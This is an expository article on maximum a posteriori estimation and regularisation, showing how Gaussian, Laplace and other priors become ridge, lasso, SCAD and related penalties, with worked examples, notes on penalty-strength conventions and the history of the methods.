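# MAP estimation and regularisation: when a log-prior is a penalty term, and when it is not

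## Bayes' rule, the posterior and its peak

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation is a Bayesian method for choosing a model's parameters. It combines the data with prior assumptions and picks the parameter values at which the resulting probability density is highest. Regularisation, a method used in curve fitting and machine learning, minimises the misfit between model and data plus a penalty, which is usually larger for larger parameters. In many common models the two methods give exactly the same parameter values, and textbooks often present regularisation as a form of MAP estimation.

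### Bayes' rule

A model with parameters θ assigns a probability, or a probability density, to every data set it could have produced. Hold the observed data D fixed, let θ vary, and this quantity becomes the likelihood, p(D|θ). The prior, p(θ), is a distribution over the parameters that the statistician fixes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines them:

p(θ|D) = p(D|θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over parameters given the data. The denominator p(D) is the evidence, or marginal likelihood. It is the likelihood averaged over the prior, ∫ p(D|θ) p(θ) dθ, and dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to one.

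*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (Ting, 2026) gives an example with four candidate models of a die, one fair and three increasingly biased toward low numbers. Each model has a prior probability of one quarter. A single roll gives a 6.

| Model of the die | Prior | Likelihood of a 6 | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.39 |
| Bad | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.29 |
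| Worse | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.20 |
| Worst | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.12 |

The fourth column sums to the evidence, about 0.106, and dividing each entry by it gives the last column. The likelihoods sum to 0.425. They need not sum to one, because the likelihood is a probability distribution over data, not over models. The fair die has the highest posterior probability, but the probability that the die is biased in one of the three ways is 0.61.

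Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior = log-likelihood + log-prior − log evidence

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the θ that maximises the log posterior also maximises the posterior. As *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022) points out, the last term does not depend on θ and has no bearing on which θ is best. A search for the peak can therefore ignore it, which is a great convenience, since the integral behind it is often intractable. (The evidence does matter for other purposes, such as comparing models.)

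Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability, but using it to learn about parameters requires a further principle. The textbook chapter *Bayesian Inference* calls the decision to make probability statements from the posterior "an axiom, or principle, not a theorem", and acknowledges that in practice the prior is often constructed somewhat arbitrarily. Interpreting a penalty as a prior introduces the same arbitrariness.

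### Density and probability

Each of the die's four possible models has an ordinary posterior probability. Most parameters, however, are continuous, and their posterior is a density. The probability that a continuous quantity takes any one exact value is zero. Ting gives the example of an orbital period, which has zero probability of equalling 365.256363... days to infinitely many decimals but can have a positive probability of lying between, say, 365.2 and 365.3. That probability is the area under the density curve over the interval, which for a narrow interval is roughly the density times the width.

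A density therefore has units of probability per unit of θ. It can exceed one, and its height at a point does not determine how much probability lies in the region around that point. For example, a posterior might have a narrow spike at 0, with standard deviation 0.01 and 10% of the probability, and a broad hump at 3, with standard deviation 1 and the other 90%. The density is about 4.0 at the top of the spike and 0.36 at the top of the hump, so the posterior peaks at 0. An interval of width 0.02 centred on 0 holds about 7% of the probability, about ten times as much as an interval of the same width centred on 3. With intervals of width 2, the one centred on 0 holds about 12% and the one centred on 3 about 61%. A very narrow interval holds the most probability when centred on the peak, but a wide one may hold much more elsewhere.

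### Three ways to pick one value

The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of θ that maximises p(D|θ), and it needs no prior. The MAP estimate, also called the posterior mode, is the value of θ that maximises the posterior density p(θ|D). The posterior mean is the average of θ over the posterior.

An extremely narrow interval of fixed width captures the most posterior probability when it is centred on the MAP estimate. The posterior mean is the number with the smallest expected squared error under the posterior.

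For any guess a, the expected squared error equals the posterior variance plus (a − posterior mean)². The variance is the same for every guess, so the best guess is the posterior mean, which makes the second term zero.

Textbooks often describe MAP more simply, as finding the most probable parameter value. In Probability for Data Science's *Maximum A Posteriori Estimation*, maximum likelihood maximises the probability of the data given a parameter, while MAP maximises the probability that the parameter equals θ given the data. Ting likewise describes the MAP estimate as the single most probable parameter values. This is correct for the die, but every value of a continuous parameter has probability zero, so there the description only makes sense if it refers to density.

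### Four measurements of one quantity

Suppose an instrument measures an unknown quantity θ four times. Each reading equals θ plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ² = 1, and the four readings average 1.5. The prior for θ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ² = 0.5. Its standard deviation is about 0.71, so before the measurements the statistician expects θ to be within two standard deviations, or about 1.4, of zero.

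Only the average of the readings matters, because the sum of their squared deviations from θ splits into 4(θ − 1.5)² and a remainder that does not contain θ. As a function of θ, the likelihood is therefore a Gaussian curve centred on 1.5 with variance 1/4, and the maximum likelihood estimate is 1.5.

Ting derives the posterior for this kind of problem by multiplying the two Gaussian curves and collecting the powers of θ in the exponent. The product is again Gaussian. Its precision, which is one over the variance, is the sum of the precision of the prior and that of the data:

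1/0.5 + 4/1 = 2 + 4 = 6

The posterior variance is 1/6, which gives a standard deviation of 0.41. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the sample mean, weighted by the two precisions:

(2 × 0 + 4 × 1.5) / 6 = 1.0

The prior has a third of the weight and the data two thirds, so the MAP estimate is 1.0, two thirds of the way from the prior mean of 0 to the maximum likelihood estimate of 1.5. About 95% of the posterior probability lies between 0.2 and 1.8. That range includes the maximum likelihood estimate, and the probability that θ exceeds 1.5 is about 11%.

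More data would reduce the weight of the prior. In a similar example in *Bayesian Inference*, ten readings with the same noise average 1.2, and the prior is a wider Gaussian with variance 2. The prior has less than 5% of the weight, and the posterior mean is 1.14.

Probability for Data Science finds the peak of the posterior by setting the derivative of the log-likelihood plus the log-prior to zero. With the numbers above, the condition is 4(1.5 − θ) − 2θ = 0, which again gives θ = 1.0. The mean and peak coincide because a Gaussian is symmetric about its single peak. The same is true of any posterior with those two properties, provided its mean exists. With such posteriors, there is no need to ask which of the two estimates a penalty produces.

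The mean and peak of a lopsided posterior generally differ. Ting gives an example in which an astronomer estimates the average number of stars per region of sky. Earlier surveys found 10 stars in 2 regions, and a new region contains 8. The prior and posterior are Gamma distributions, which are defined on positive numbers and have a longer tail to the right. The posterior mean is 18/3 = 6 stars per region, while the peak is at 17/3, or about 5.7. The gap is small and shrinks further as counts accumulate.

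### Flat and improper priors

A prior is proper if its total mass is finite, so that a constant can scale it to one. All the priors so far are proper, and so is a flat prior over a bounded range. *Bayesian Inference* takes a coin with an unknown probability of heads, assigns a uniform prior between 0 and 1, and supposes 10 heads in 40 tosses. Under a flat prior the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, so the MAP estimate equals the maximum likelihood estimate, 10/40 = 0.25. The posterior is slightly skewed, so its mean is a little higher, at 11/42, or about 0.26.

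A flat prior over the whole real line is improper because the area under it is infinite, so it cannot be scaled to integrate to one. Statisticians still use such priors because the posterior may be proper, as *Horseshoe Regularization for Machine Learning in Complex and Deep Models* (2019) notes. With a flat prior, the four measurements give a proper posterior, a Gaussian centred on 1.5 with standard deviation 0.5.

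One justification treats the improper flat prior as the limit of proper priors with increasing variance. The estimate is 1.0 with a prior variance of 0.5, 1.43 with a variance of 5, and 1.499 with a variance of 500. These estimates approach 1.5, the estimate under the flat prior, so the flat prior can stand in for a very wide proper prior.

With a flat prior, the posterior and its peak may not exist. Suppose a coin lands heads three times out of three, and we place a flat prior over all real numbers on its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of heads to that of tails. The likelihood rises toward one as the log-odds grow, so the area under it is infinite. This makes the evidence infinite, so there is no posterior distribution. There is also no peak, because every increase in the log-odds improves the fit.

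### Overfitting and penalised loss

The last case is also an example of overfitting, the problem that regularisation addresses. A model overfits when it follows the accidents of its data set so closely that it does worse on new data. Maximum likelihood is prone to this in flexible models. *Probabilistic Learning* states that a rich enough space of models always includes one that gives the observed data set probability one, and that a decision tree can overfit in this way because it can represent any discrete function. Overfitting can also occur with a single reading. Suppose a Gaussian has unknown mean and variance, and the only reading is 6. With the mean set to 6, the likelihood grows without bound as the variance shrinks to zero, and in the limit the fitted model predicts that every future reading will be 6.

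The usual remedy is a penalised loss. Instead of minimising the misfit alone, the fitting procedure minimises

data-fit loss + λ × penalty

where the penalty depends only on the parameters and the penalty strength λ sets how much it counts. At λ = 0 the fit depends on the data alone, and a very large λ all but fixes the parameters at the values with the lowest penalty. For the four measurements, the sum of squared deviations has its minimum at 1.5, and the same sum plus 2θ² has its minimum at 1.0, the same value as the posterior peak.

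Some uses of penalties can be explained without Bayes' rule. In inverse problems, which involve recovering a quantity from indirect measurements, small errors in the data can cause enormous errors in the solution. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) illustrates this with differentiation. A ripple of height 0.01 that oscillates 100 times over the unit interval is barely visible when added to a measured function, but it changes the derivative by as much as 6.3. An engineer can suppress such errors by penalising strongly oscillating solutions, without any belief about how probable different solutions are.

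In the Bayesian reading, many of these penalties express prior beliefs. *Horseshoe Regularization* states that minimising the penalised loss amounts to finding the mode of a posterior if the data-fit loss is proportional to the negative log-likelihood of a suitable model. For squared penalties, *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) states plainly that this minimisation is equivalent to MAP estimation under a Gaussian prior. In everyday use, people often omit the conditions and say only that regularised loss minimisation is MAP estimation.

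## How a log-prior becomes a penalty

A few lines of algebra show that minimising a penalised loss is equivalent to finding the peak of a posterior. Most practical mistakes concern the size of the penalty, which the same algebra gives exactly. The size depends on the noise in the data, the width of the prior and the convention for writing the loss.

### From the posterior to a penalised loss

Changing the sign of the log posterior gives

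−log p(θ|D) = −log p(D|θ) − log p(θ) + log p(D)

The θ that maximises the posterior minimises the left-hand side, and the evidence term can again be ignored. If the n observations are independent given θ, the likelihood is a product of n factors and its logarithm is a sum. The MAP estimate is therefore the θ that minimises

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ|θ) − log p(θ)

The first term is the data-fit loss, and the second is the penalty.

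In *The unified maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework for neuronal system identification* (2018), a review of methods for predicting how sensory neurons respond to stimuli, Wu, Deniz and colleagues explain why minus the log-likelihood is a sensible measure of misfit. No model can predict random noise, so a residual (the gap between an observation and its prediction) should add little to the misfit if noise could easily have produced it and a lot if noise would rarely do so. Minus the logarithm of the noise density has this property. The penalty likewise grows as the prior density of the parameters falls.

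Suppose the noise is Gaussian with known variance σ², and let f(xᵢ) be the model's prediction for observation i. Each observation then contributes

−log p(yᵢ|θ) = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / 2σ² + ½ log(2πσ²)

If each parameter θⱼ has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ², then

−log p(θ) = Σⱼ θⱼ² / 2τ² + constant

Adding the two, dropping the constants and multiplying by 2σ² gives

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (σ²/τ²) Σⱼ θⱼ²

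With independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² and an independent zero-mean Gaussian prior of variance τ² on each parameter, MAP estimation is least squares with a squared penalty of strength λ = σ²/τ². When the predictions are linear in the parameters, it is ridge regression. Noisier data raise λ and a wider prior lowers it. Doubling both variances leaves the estimate unchanged, although in a linear model it doubles the posterior variance.

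We can drop the term ½ log(2πσ²) only because σ² is known. If we estimated σ² along with θ, we would have to keep it, because otherwise a huge σ² would bring the misfit term close to zero for any θ.

For the lasso, the prior on each parameter is a Laplace distribution, with density exp(−|θⱼ|/b) / 2b. It has a sharp peak at zero, heavier tails than a Gaussian, and variance 2b². Minus its logarithm is |θⱼ|/b plus a constant. Multiplying everything by σ² this time gives

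½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (σ²/b) Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The penalty strength is λ = σ²/b when the data-fit loss is half the squared error.

A loss and a penalty can also be converted into a likelihood and a prior. *Weighted Bayesian Bootstrap for Scalable Bayes* (Newton, Polson and Xu, 2018) starts from a loss l and a penalty λφ, and defines a likelihood proportional to exp(−l) and a prior proportional to exp(−λφ). For some losses and penalties, however, this conversion does not produce a probability distribution.

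### Ridge and lasso on the four measurements

For the four measurements, σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.5, so the ridge penalty strength is σ²/τ² = 2. Writing ȳ for the sample mean and dropping terms that don't depend on θ, the penalised loss is 4(ȳ − θ)² + 2θ². Its minimum is at θ = 4ȳ/6, or two thirds of the sample mean. A sample mean of 1.5 gives an estimate of 1.0, and a sample mean of 0.4 gives about 0.27.

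A Laplace prior with the same variance, 0.5, has scale b = 0.5, so σ²/b is also 2. The penalised loss is now 2(ȳ − θ)² + 2|θ|. For positive θ its slope is −4(ȳ − θ) + 2, which is zero at θ = ȳ − 0.5. A sample mean of 1.5 again gives an estimate of 1.0. With a sample mean of 0.4 the formula would give −0.1, but it holds only for positive θ, and the minimum is at exactly zero.

| Sample mean | Ridge estimate | Lasso estimate |
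|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

The zeros come from the corner in the graph of |θ|. With a sample mean of 0.4, increasing θ from 0 initially reduces the misfit at a rate of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 per unit but raises the penalty at a rate of 2, so the total goes up. Decreasing θ from 0 raises both. The estimate stays at zero for every sample mean between −0.5 and 0.5, because the misfit never falls faster than the penalty rises. A squared penalty is flat at zero instead of having a corner, so any nonzero sample mean moves the estimate away from zero.

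Newton and colleagues give the same rule for a single reading with noise variance 1. It subtracts λ from readings above λ, adds λ to readings below −λ, and sets the rest to zero. Statisticians call this soft thresholding. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, explains the general case with a drawing for two coefficients. Limiting the sum of absolute values confines the coefficients to a diamond, and limiting the sum of squares confines them to a circle. The estimate is the point where the contours of the squared error, ellipses around the least-squares solution, first touch the region. Unlike the circle, the diamond has corners, where one coefficient is zero, and the contours often touch it there.

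With a Laplace prior, the posterior mode can be exactly zero, but the posterior probability that θ equals zero is still zero because the prior is continuous.

The two priors also differ when a model has several parameters. Polson and Sokolov (2019) give an example with two nearly identical predictors in *Bayesian Regularization*. In one version, the first observation has predictor values (1, 1) and outcome 2, and the second has predictor values (1, 1.01) and an outcome of either 2 or 2.01. Least squares gives the coefficients (2, 0) in the first case and (1, 1) in the second, although the outcome differs by only half a percent. Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 gives about (0.97, 0.98) in both cases. The squares of the coefficients sum to 2 at (1, 1) and 4 at (2, 0), so the squared penalty favours spreading the effect evenly. The absolute values sum to 2 at both points, so a Laplace prior has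 the same density at each and does not favour the even split.

### Other priors and their penalties

Taking minus the logarithm likewise turns any other prior density into a penalty. The penalties in the table below are added to a summed negative log-likelihood, and constants are left out.

| Prior | Penalty | Name and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance τ² | θ²/2τ² | Ridge: shrinks estimates in proportion to their size |
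| Laplace, scale b | ∣θ∣/b | Lasso: subtracts a fixed amount and sets small estimates to zero |
| Density proportional to exp(−a∣θ∣ − cθ²) | a∣θ∣ + cθ² | Elastic net: does both |
| Student-t, ν degrees of freedom, scale s | ½(ν + 1) log(1 + θ²/νs²) | Shrinks large estimates very little |
| Generalised double Pareto, shape α, scale a | (α + 1) log(1 + ∣θ∣/a) | Log penalty: can give exact zeros, shrinks large estimates very little |
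| Density proportional to exp(−‖θ_g‖/b) for each group g | Σ ‖θ_g‖/b over groups | Group lasso: sets whole groups to zero together |
| Uniform on a bounded set | 0 inside the set, infinite outside | Hard constraint |
| Gaussian centred on earlier weights θ₀ | ‖θ − θ₀‖²/2τ² | L2 to a starting point |
| Gaussian centred on θ₀, variance 1/Fⱼ for weight j | ½ Σ Fⱼ(θⱼ − θ₀ⱼ)² | Elastic weight consolidation |

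Heavy tails matter most when the data conflict with the prior. In the running example, a sample mean of 3.0 gives an estimate of about 2.83 under a Cauchy prior (a Student-t with one degree of freedom) of scale 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the lasso and 2.0 for ridge. However, the Cauchy penalty is not convex, so the loss can have more than one minimum.

The horseshoe prior, which Polson and Sokolov also list, has heavy tails and an infinite density at zero. The posterior density is then infinite at zero too, whatever the data, so its mode is uninformative and the prior is unsuitable for this recipe.

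A hard constraint behaves differently from a smooth penalty. If θ must lie between −1 and 1, a sample mean of 1.5 gives an estimate of 1.0, the same as ridge and lasso, but a sample mean of 0.4 stays at 0.4. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, relate the constraint to a penalty. When the estimate must lie within a sphere of radius R, it is the least-squares solution if that lies inside the sphere, and otherwise the ridge estimate for the λ that shrinks its length to R. That λ depends on the data. In the running example, with R = 1, it is 2 for a sample mean of 1.5 and 8 for a sample mean of 3.0, while a sample mean of 0.4 requires no penalty. A fixed constraint and a fixed penalty can therefore give the same estimate on one data set but correspond to different priors.

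In the last two rows of the table, old results serve as a prior for new data. Elastic weight consolidation is a method for training a neural network on a second task while keeping its performance on the first. Its θ₀ is the set of weights after the first task, and Fⱼ, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the first task's likelihood falls as weight j changes.

In the running example, using the old posterior as the new prior gives exactly the same estimate as analysing all the data together. After four readings averaging 1.5, the posterior is Gaussian with mean 1.0 and variance 1/6. Suppose four more readings average 0.4. With the old posterior as the prior, the MAP estimate minimises 2(0.4 − θ)² + 3(θ − 1)², which gives θ = 0.76. All eight readings average 0.95, and combining them with the original prior also gives 8 × 0.95/10 = 0.76. In a neural network, the Gaussian only approximates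 the first task's posterior, so the two estimates no longer agree exactly.

### Sums, averages and factors of two

Dividing an objective by 2 or by n doesn't change where its minimum is, but it does change the coefficient of the penalty. Papers and software packages follow different conventions. In this table, all the λ values in a column correspond to the same prior. The numbers come from the running example, with σ² = 1, τ² = 0.5, b = 0.5 and n = 4.

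| Data-fit loss | Penalty λΣθ² | Penalty ½λΣθ² | Penalty λΣ∣θ∣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | σ²/τ² = 2 | 2σ²/τ² = 4 | 2σ²/b = 4 |
| Half the sum | σ²/2τ² = 1 | σ²/τ² = 2 | σ²/b = 2 |
| Mean squared error | σ²/nτ² = 0.5 | 2σ²/nτ² = 1 | 2σ²/nb = 1 |
| Half the mean | σ²/2nτ² = 0.25 | σ²/nτ² = 0.5 | σ²/nb = 0.5 |

Even standard references contain errors in this conversion. Tibshirani adds λΣ|θ| to the full sum of squared errors and gives the scale of the matching Laplace prior as 1/λ. The correct scale is 2σ²/λ, which equals 1/λ only when the noise variance σ² is one half. Polson and Sokolov correctly give the lasso factor as 2σ²/b, but their general formula for the log posterior multiplies the squared error by σ² instead of dividing by it.

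Confusion also arises because some authors tie the width of the prior to the noise. Park and Casella (2008) use a Laplace prior with scale σ/λ, so the penalty weight is σλ in their notation when the loss is half the squared error. They treat σ² as unknown, and their choice of scale then guarantees that the joint posterior has a single peak.

Confusing a sum with an average does more damage than a factor of two. The negative log-likelihood has one term per observation, whereas the log-prior appears once. Dividing the whole objective by n gives

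(1/n) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ|θ) + (1/n)(−log p(θ))

If the prior is fixed, the penalty weight λ on an averaged loss must therefore fall as 1/n. Keeping λ constant as the data set grows implicitly narrows the prior.

In the running example, with four readings, the prior variance of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 0.5 on the mean squared error. If the statistician instead takes 400 readings that also average 1.5, the estimate under the original prior is 400 × 1.5/402, or 1.49. Keeping λ at 0.5 gives 1.0 again, because a constant λ on an averaged loss gives the prior the same weight relative to the data however many readings there are. With 400 readings, λ = 0.5 corresponds to a prior variance of 0.005, down from 0.5.

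The same applies to classifiers. Their usual loss is the cross-entropy, which *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* writes as an average of negative log-likelihoods over the data set. Adding a penalty of ½λΣθ² to this average implies a prior variance of 1/(nλ). For λ = 0.0001 and 50,000 training examples, the variance is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.45. With a million examples and the same λ, the standard deviation is 0.1.

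Training on mini-batches, small random subsets of the data, adds another chance for error. The average loss over a batch estimates the average loss over the full data set of n examples, so the right penalty is still the log-prior term divided by n. If the code instead sums the loss over a batch of B examples, the log-prior term must be multiplied by B/n. Without this factor, the code counts the prior once per batch. With 50,000 examples in batches of 100, that is 500 times per pass through the data, which makes the implied standard deviation of a Gaussian prior about 22 times too small.

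### Penalties first, priors later

Penalties were introduced to mathematics to stabilise unstable problems. Bednarski and Roith list Jacques Hadamard's three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. According to Polson and Sokolov, researchers long believed that problems failing the third condition had little practical value, until the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov published a paper on them in 1943. In 1963 Tikhonov proposed solving them by minimising a misfit plus a weighted penalty on the distance from a reference value. Much of the early Soviet work aimed to prove that the penalised solutions converge to the solution of the original problem.

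Arthur Hoerl proposed ridge regression in 1962 as a remedy for correlated predictors. In 1970, Hoerl and Kennard argued for it mainly on grounds of accuracy, proving that some λ above zero always gives a smaller expected squared error in the coefficients than least squares does. They also noted briefly that a ridge estimate is the posterior mean under a normal prior with variance σ²/λ. They added that readers who dislike treating the coefficients as random can think of the method as constrained estimation instead.

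Also in 1970, George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba established a correspondence between Bayesian estimation with a prior over whole functions and smoothing splines, which are curves that balance closeness to the data against smoothness. Donald Marquardt, who worked on ridge regression in the same period, later took the stronger position that "all good data modeling must involve the explicit imposition of prior information" (Marquardt, 1982), through the design of the experiment, biased estimators such as ridge, or both.

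Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, added a complexity penalty to a neural network's training loss and interpreted it as an assumption about the prior distribution of the weights. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, analysed the squared penalty without any Bayesian argument. David MacKay's 1992 Bayesian framework for neural networks treats penalty strengths as parameters of a prior, which the evidence (the marginal likelihood) can help to set.

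*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) derives the same penalty from data compression. It adds the lengths of two messages, one describing the weights and the other the errors. If both messages use Gaussian codes, their lengths are proportional to the sums of squared weights and squared errors, and the ratio of the weight coefficient to the error coefficient is again σ²/τ².

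Absolute-value penalties have a similar history. Polson and Sokolov credit Peter Williams with using a Laplace prior for neural networks in 1995, a year before Tibshirani introduced the lasso. Tibshirani wanted a method as stable as ridge regression that also set some coefficients to exactly zero, and mentioned the Laplace prior only briefly.

### What a tuned λ measures

Penalties came first, so people who use them may not hold the corresponding beliefs. A prior is fixed before anyone sees the data, but people usually choose λ in some other way.

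Tibshirani's simulations are good evidence that the shape of a penalty acts like an assumption about the parameters. He simulated data sets with 20 observations and eight predictors, and tuned each method by cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and measuring the error on the rest). When all eight true coefficients were 0.85, the median squared error was 2.30 for ridge, between 4.87 and 5.85 for three versions of the lasso, and 6.50 for least squares. When one coefficient was 5 and the other seven were zero, it was between 0.89 and 1.26 for the lasso, 2.89 for least squares and 3.53 for ridge. Each penalty did well when the true coefficients resembled typical draws from its prior. In the second case they did not resemble draws from ridge's prior, and ridge did worse than least squares even with λ tuned.

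For ridge, the best penalty strength also has a clear meaning. Suppose θ is a fixed, unknown number and the estimate is nȳ/(n + λ). Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

(nσ² + λ²θ²) / (n + λ)²

The λ that minimises this is σ²/θ². The sample size cancels, and the result is σ²/τ² with the parameter's actual squared value in place of the prior variance. Krogh and Hertz obtain the corresponding result for a linear network with many weights, where the best λ is the noise variance divided by the mean squared true weight. The calculation uses no prior belief about the weights. A λ tuned for prediction estimates how large the weights actually are relative to the noise, which a well-informed prior would also have encoded.

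Data may determine this ratio only loosely. Krogh and Hertz also trained a network of about 8,400 weights to pronounce English words, with training sets of 400 to 5,000 words. They report that λ = 0.00005, 0.00008 and 0.0001 gave basically the same curves. The smallest and largest of these values correspond to priors whose variances differ by a factor of two.

Lasso theory gives a different basis for choosing λ. Tibshirani reports a result of David Donoho and Iain Johnstone for orthogonal predictors scaled to length one. With p coefficients, a threshold of σ√(2 log p) brings the lasso's error close to the error we could achieve if we knew in advance which coefficients were worth keeping. The threshold is roughly the size of the largest of p pure noise values, so it removes most predictors that have no real effect.

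In the more common scaling, where each predictor's squared values sum to n, the equivalent λ is σ√(2n log p) when the loss is half the squared error. Setting this equal to σ²/b gives the implied Laplace scale, b = σ/√(2n log p). With σ = 1 and 1,000 predictors, b is about 0.027 for 100 observations and 0.0027 for 10,000.

The dependence on p could reflect a belief that the predictors together have limited explanatory power, so each effect is likely to be smaller when there are more of them. The dependence on n is much harder to defend. Larger studies may look for smaller effects, but the formula also applies to a single study as its observations accumulate, and a belief held before seeing any data cannot change as the data arrive. On an averaged loss, the penalty falls as 1/n under a fixed prior but as 1/√n under this theory.

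Cross-validation goes further and chooses λ from the data. Tibshirani compared three data-based ways of setting the lasso's constraint, which he expressed as a fraction of the total absolute size of the least-squares coefficients. In the simulation with eight equal coefficients, the average fraction was 0.50 with ordinary cross-validation, 0.55 with a formula based on an estimate of risk, and 0.69 with generalised cross-validation. The three procedures differ in how they estimate prediction error, not in any opinion about the coefficients.

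A λ chosen this way can still be used in a Bayesian calculation. Newton and colleagues chose it by cross-validation on a data set of 442 diabetes patients, then used it to approximate the posterior for the same patients. This uses the data twice, and the resulting posterior leaves out the uncertainty about λ. Polson and Sokolov describe an alternative that gives the Laplace scale b its own distribution and samples it together with the coefficients, which removes the need for cross-validation.

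## Penalties and losses that match no probability distribution

Converting a loss back into a likelihood, exp(−loss), and a penalty back into a prior, exp(−penalty), works only if each meets a condition.

A penalty corresponds to a proper prior if the integral of exp(−penalty) over θ is finite. A loss corresponds to a likelihood if exp(−loss), summed or integrated over all possible outcomes, has the same finite total for every θ. If the total varied with θ, dividing by it would add its logarithm to the loss, which could move the minimum.

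### Penalties that level off

In the running example, the lasso's fixed subtraction turns a sample mean of 3.0 into 2.5, although readings that far from zero leave little doubt that θ is large. In 2001 Fan and Li proposed SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation), a penalty without this bias. Fan and Lv (2009) write in *Non-Concave Penalized Likelihood with NP-Dimensionality* that Fan and Li wanted estimates that are exactly zero for small effects, nearly unbiased for large ones, and continuous in the data.

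SCAD rises with slope λ until |θ| reaches λ, like the lasso. The slope then falls linearly to zero at |θ| = aλ, where a is usually 3.7, after which the penalty stays at (a + 1)λ²/2. The minimax concave penalty (MCP), which Zhang published in 2010, starts with the same slope but begins to flatten immediately, and it levels off at aλ²/2.

We can compare the three penalties on the four measurements using the data-fit loss ½(ȳ − θ)², with λ = 0.5 and a = 3.7. All three then give an estimate of zero for any sample mean up to 0.5.

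| Sample mean | Lasso | SCAD | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| 3.0 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The average of four readings has variance 1/4, so the negative log posterior is four times this objective, and the implied prior density is proportional to exp(−4 × penalty). For SCAD, this exponential falls from 1 at θ = 0 to 0.095 at |θ| = 1.85 and stays there for all larger |θ|. The area under it is infinite, so the prior is improper. The MCP prior is improper for the same reason, with the exponential levelling off at 0.157.

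*Smooth SCAD* (Kulkarni, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) replaces SCAD's straight-line transition with a cosine curve and derives a prior for the result. The paper describes this prior as nonintegrable and as a device for producing a MAP estimate. It also states that the posterior mode reproduces the estimator exactly, but the two differ for observations between λ and aλ. The estimator subtracts the penalty's slope at the observation, whereas the mode subtracts the slope at the mode itself. With a = 3.7, an observation of 2λ gives an estimate of 1.30λ but a posterior mode of λ.

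Zhang and Li (2013), in *Compound Poisson Processes, Latent Shrinkage Priors and Bayesian Nonconvex Penalization*, study a family of penalties for which exp(−penalty) is an average of curves exp(−η|θ|) with a random shrinkage rate η. For the penalty c(1 − exp(−γ|θ|)), which levels off at c, the rate is γ times a Poisson random number with mean c. The Poisson number is zero with probability exp(−c), and then η = 0 and the curve is flat. A flat curve has infinite area, so exp(−penalty) does too and cannot be normalised into a probability density. Zhang and Li call such functions pseudo-priors.

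A penalty can also grow without bound and still match no probability distribution. The log penalty c log(1 + |θ|/s) corresponds to a density that falls like |θ|^−c for large θ, and the area under it is finite only if c is greater than 1. Here c is the penalty's coefficient when the loss is the summed negative log-likelihood. If the loss is averaged instead, a coefficient of 0.01 is equivalent to c = 10 with 1,000 observations, which gives a proper prior, but to c = 0.5 with 50 observations, which does not. The plain logarithm, c log|θ|, gives an improper prior at every strength, because the area under |θ|^−c is infinite in the tails when c is at most 1 and infinite around zero when c is at least 1.

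Other penalties imply priors with infinite mass because they are constant along certain directions. A smoothing spline penalises the squared second derivative of a curve, so every straight line has zero penalty. Total variation penalises the absolute differences between neighbouring values, so adding the same number to every value leaves the penalty unchanged. Newton and colleagues fit 500 simulated values with cubic trend filtering, which penalises fourth-order differences. That penalty is zero for any cubic polynomial, so the implied prior is flat in four of its 500 dimensions. Regression software commonly leaves the intercept unpenalised, which makes the prior flat in one direction.

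### When the posterior is proper all the same

In *Discussion* (2008), a comment on a paper about fitting SCAD-type penalties, Meng remarks that allowing improper priors "seems to make this equivalence almost completely general". *Rejoinder* (2008), which replies to Meng and other discussants, grants that Bayesians may regard SCAD as the MAP estimate under a "SCAD prior", but adds that they had no such prior available when Fan and Li invented the estimator.

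Meng's remark holds for squared-error loss with a full-rank design, meaning that no predictor is a linear combination of the others. If the penalty is never negative, exp(−penalty) is at most 1, so likelihood times prior never exceeds the likelihood. As a function of θ, the likelihood is a Gaussian curve with finite area, so the posterior is proper. The posteriors for SCAD and MCP on the four measurements are therefore proper. If a prior is flat only in certain directions, the data only have to determine θ in those directions for the posterior to be proper. With Gaussian noise, one observation is enough for an intercept, and two at different positions are enough for the straight lines that a smoothing spline does not penalise.

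Some researchers rely on this when they sample from the whole posterior. *Empirical Likelihood Based Bayesian Variable Selection* (2022) uses exp(−SCAD) as a prior in a Markov chain Monte Carlo simulation. At each step it replaces the SCAD curve with a straight line, which gives each coefficient a Laplace prior with its own rate. Once a coefficient's magnitude exceeds 3.7λ, that rate is zero and only the data constrain the coefficient.

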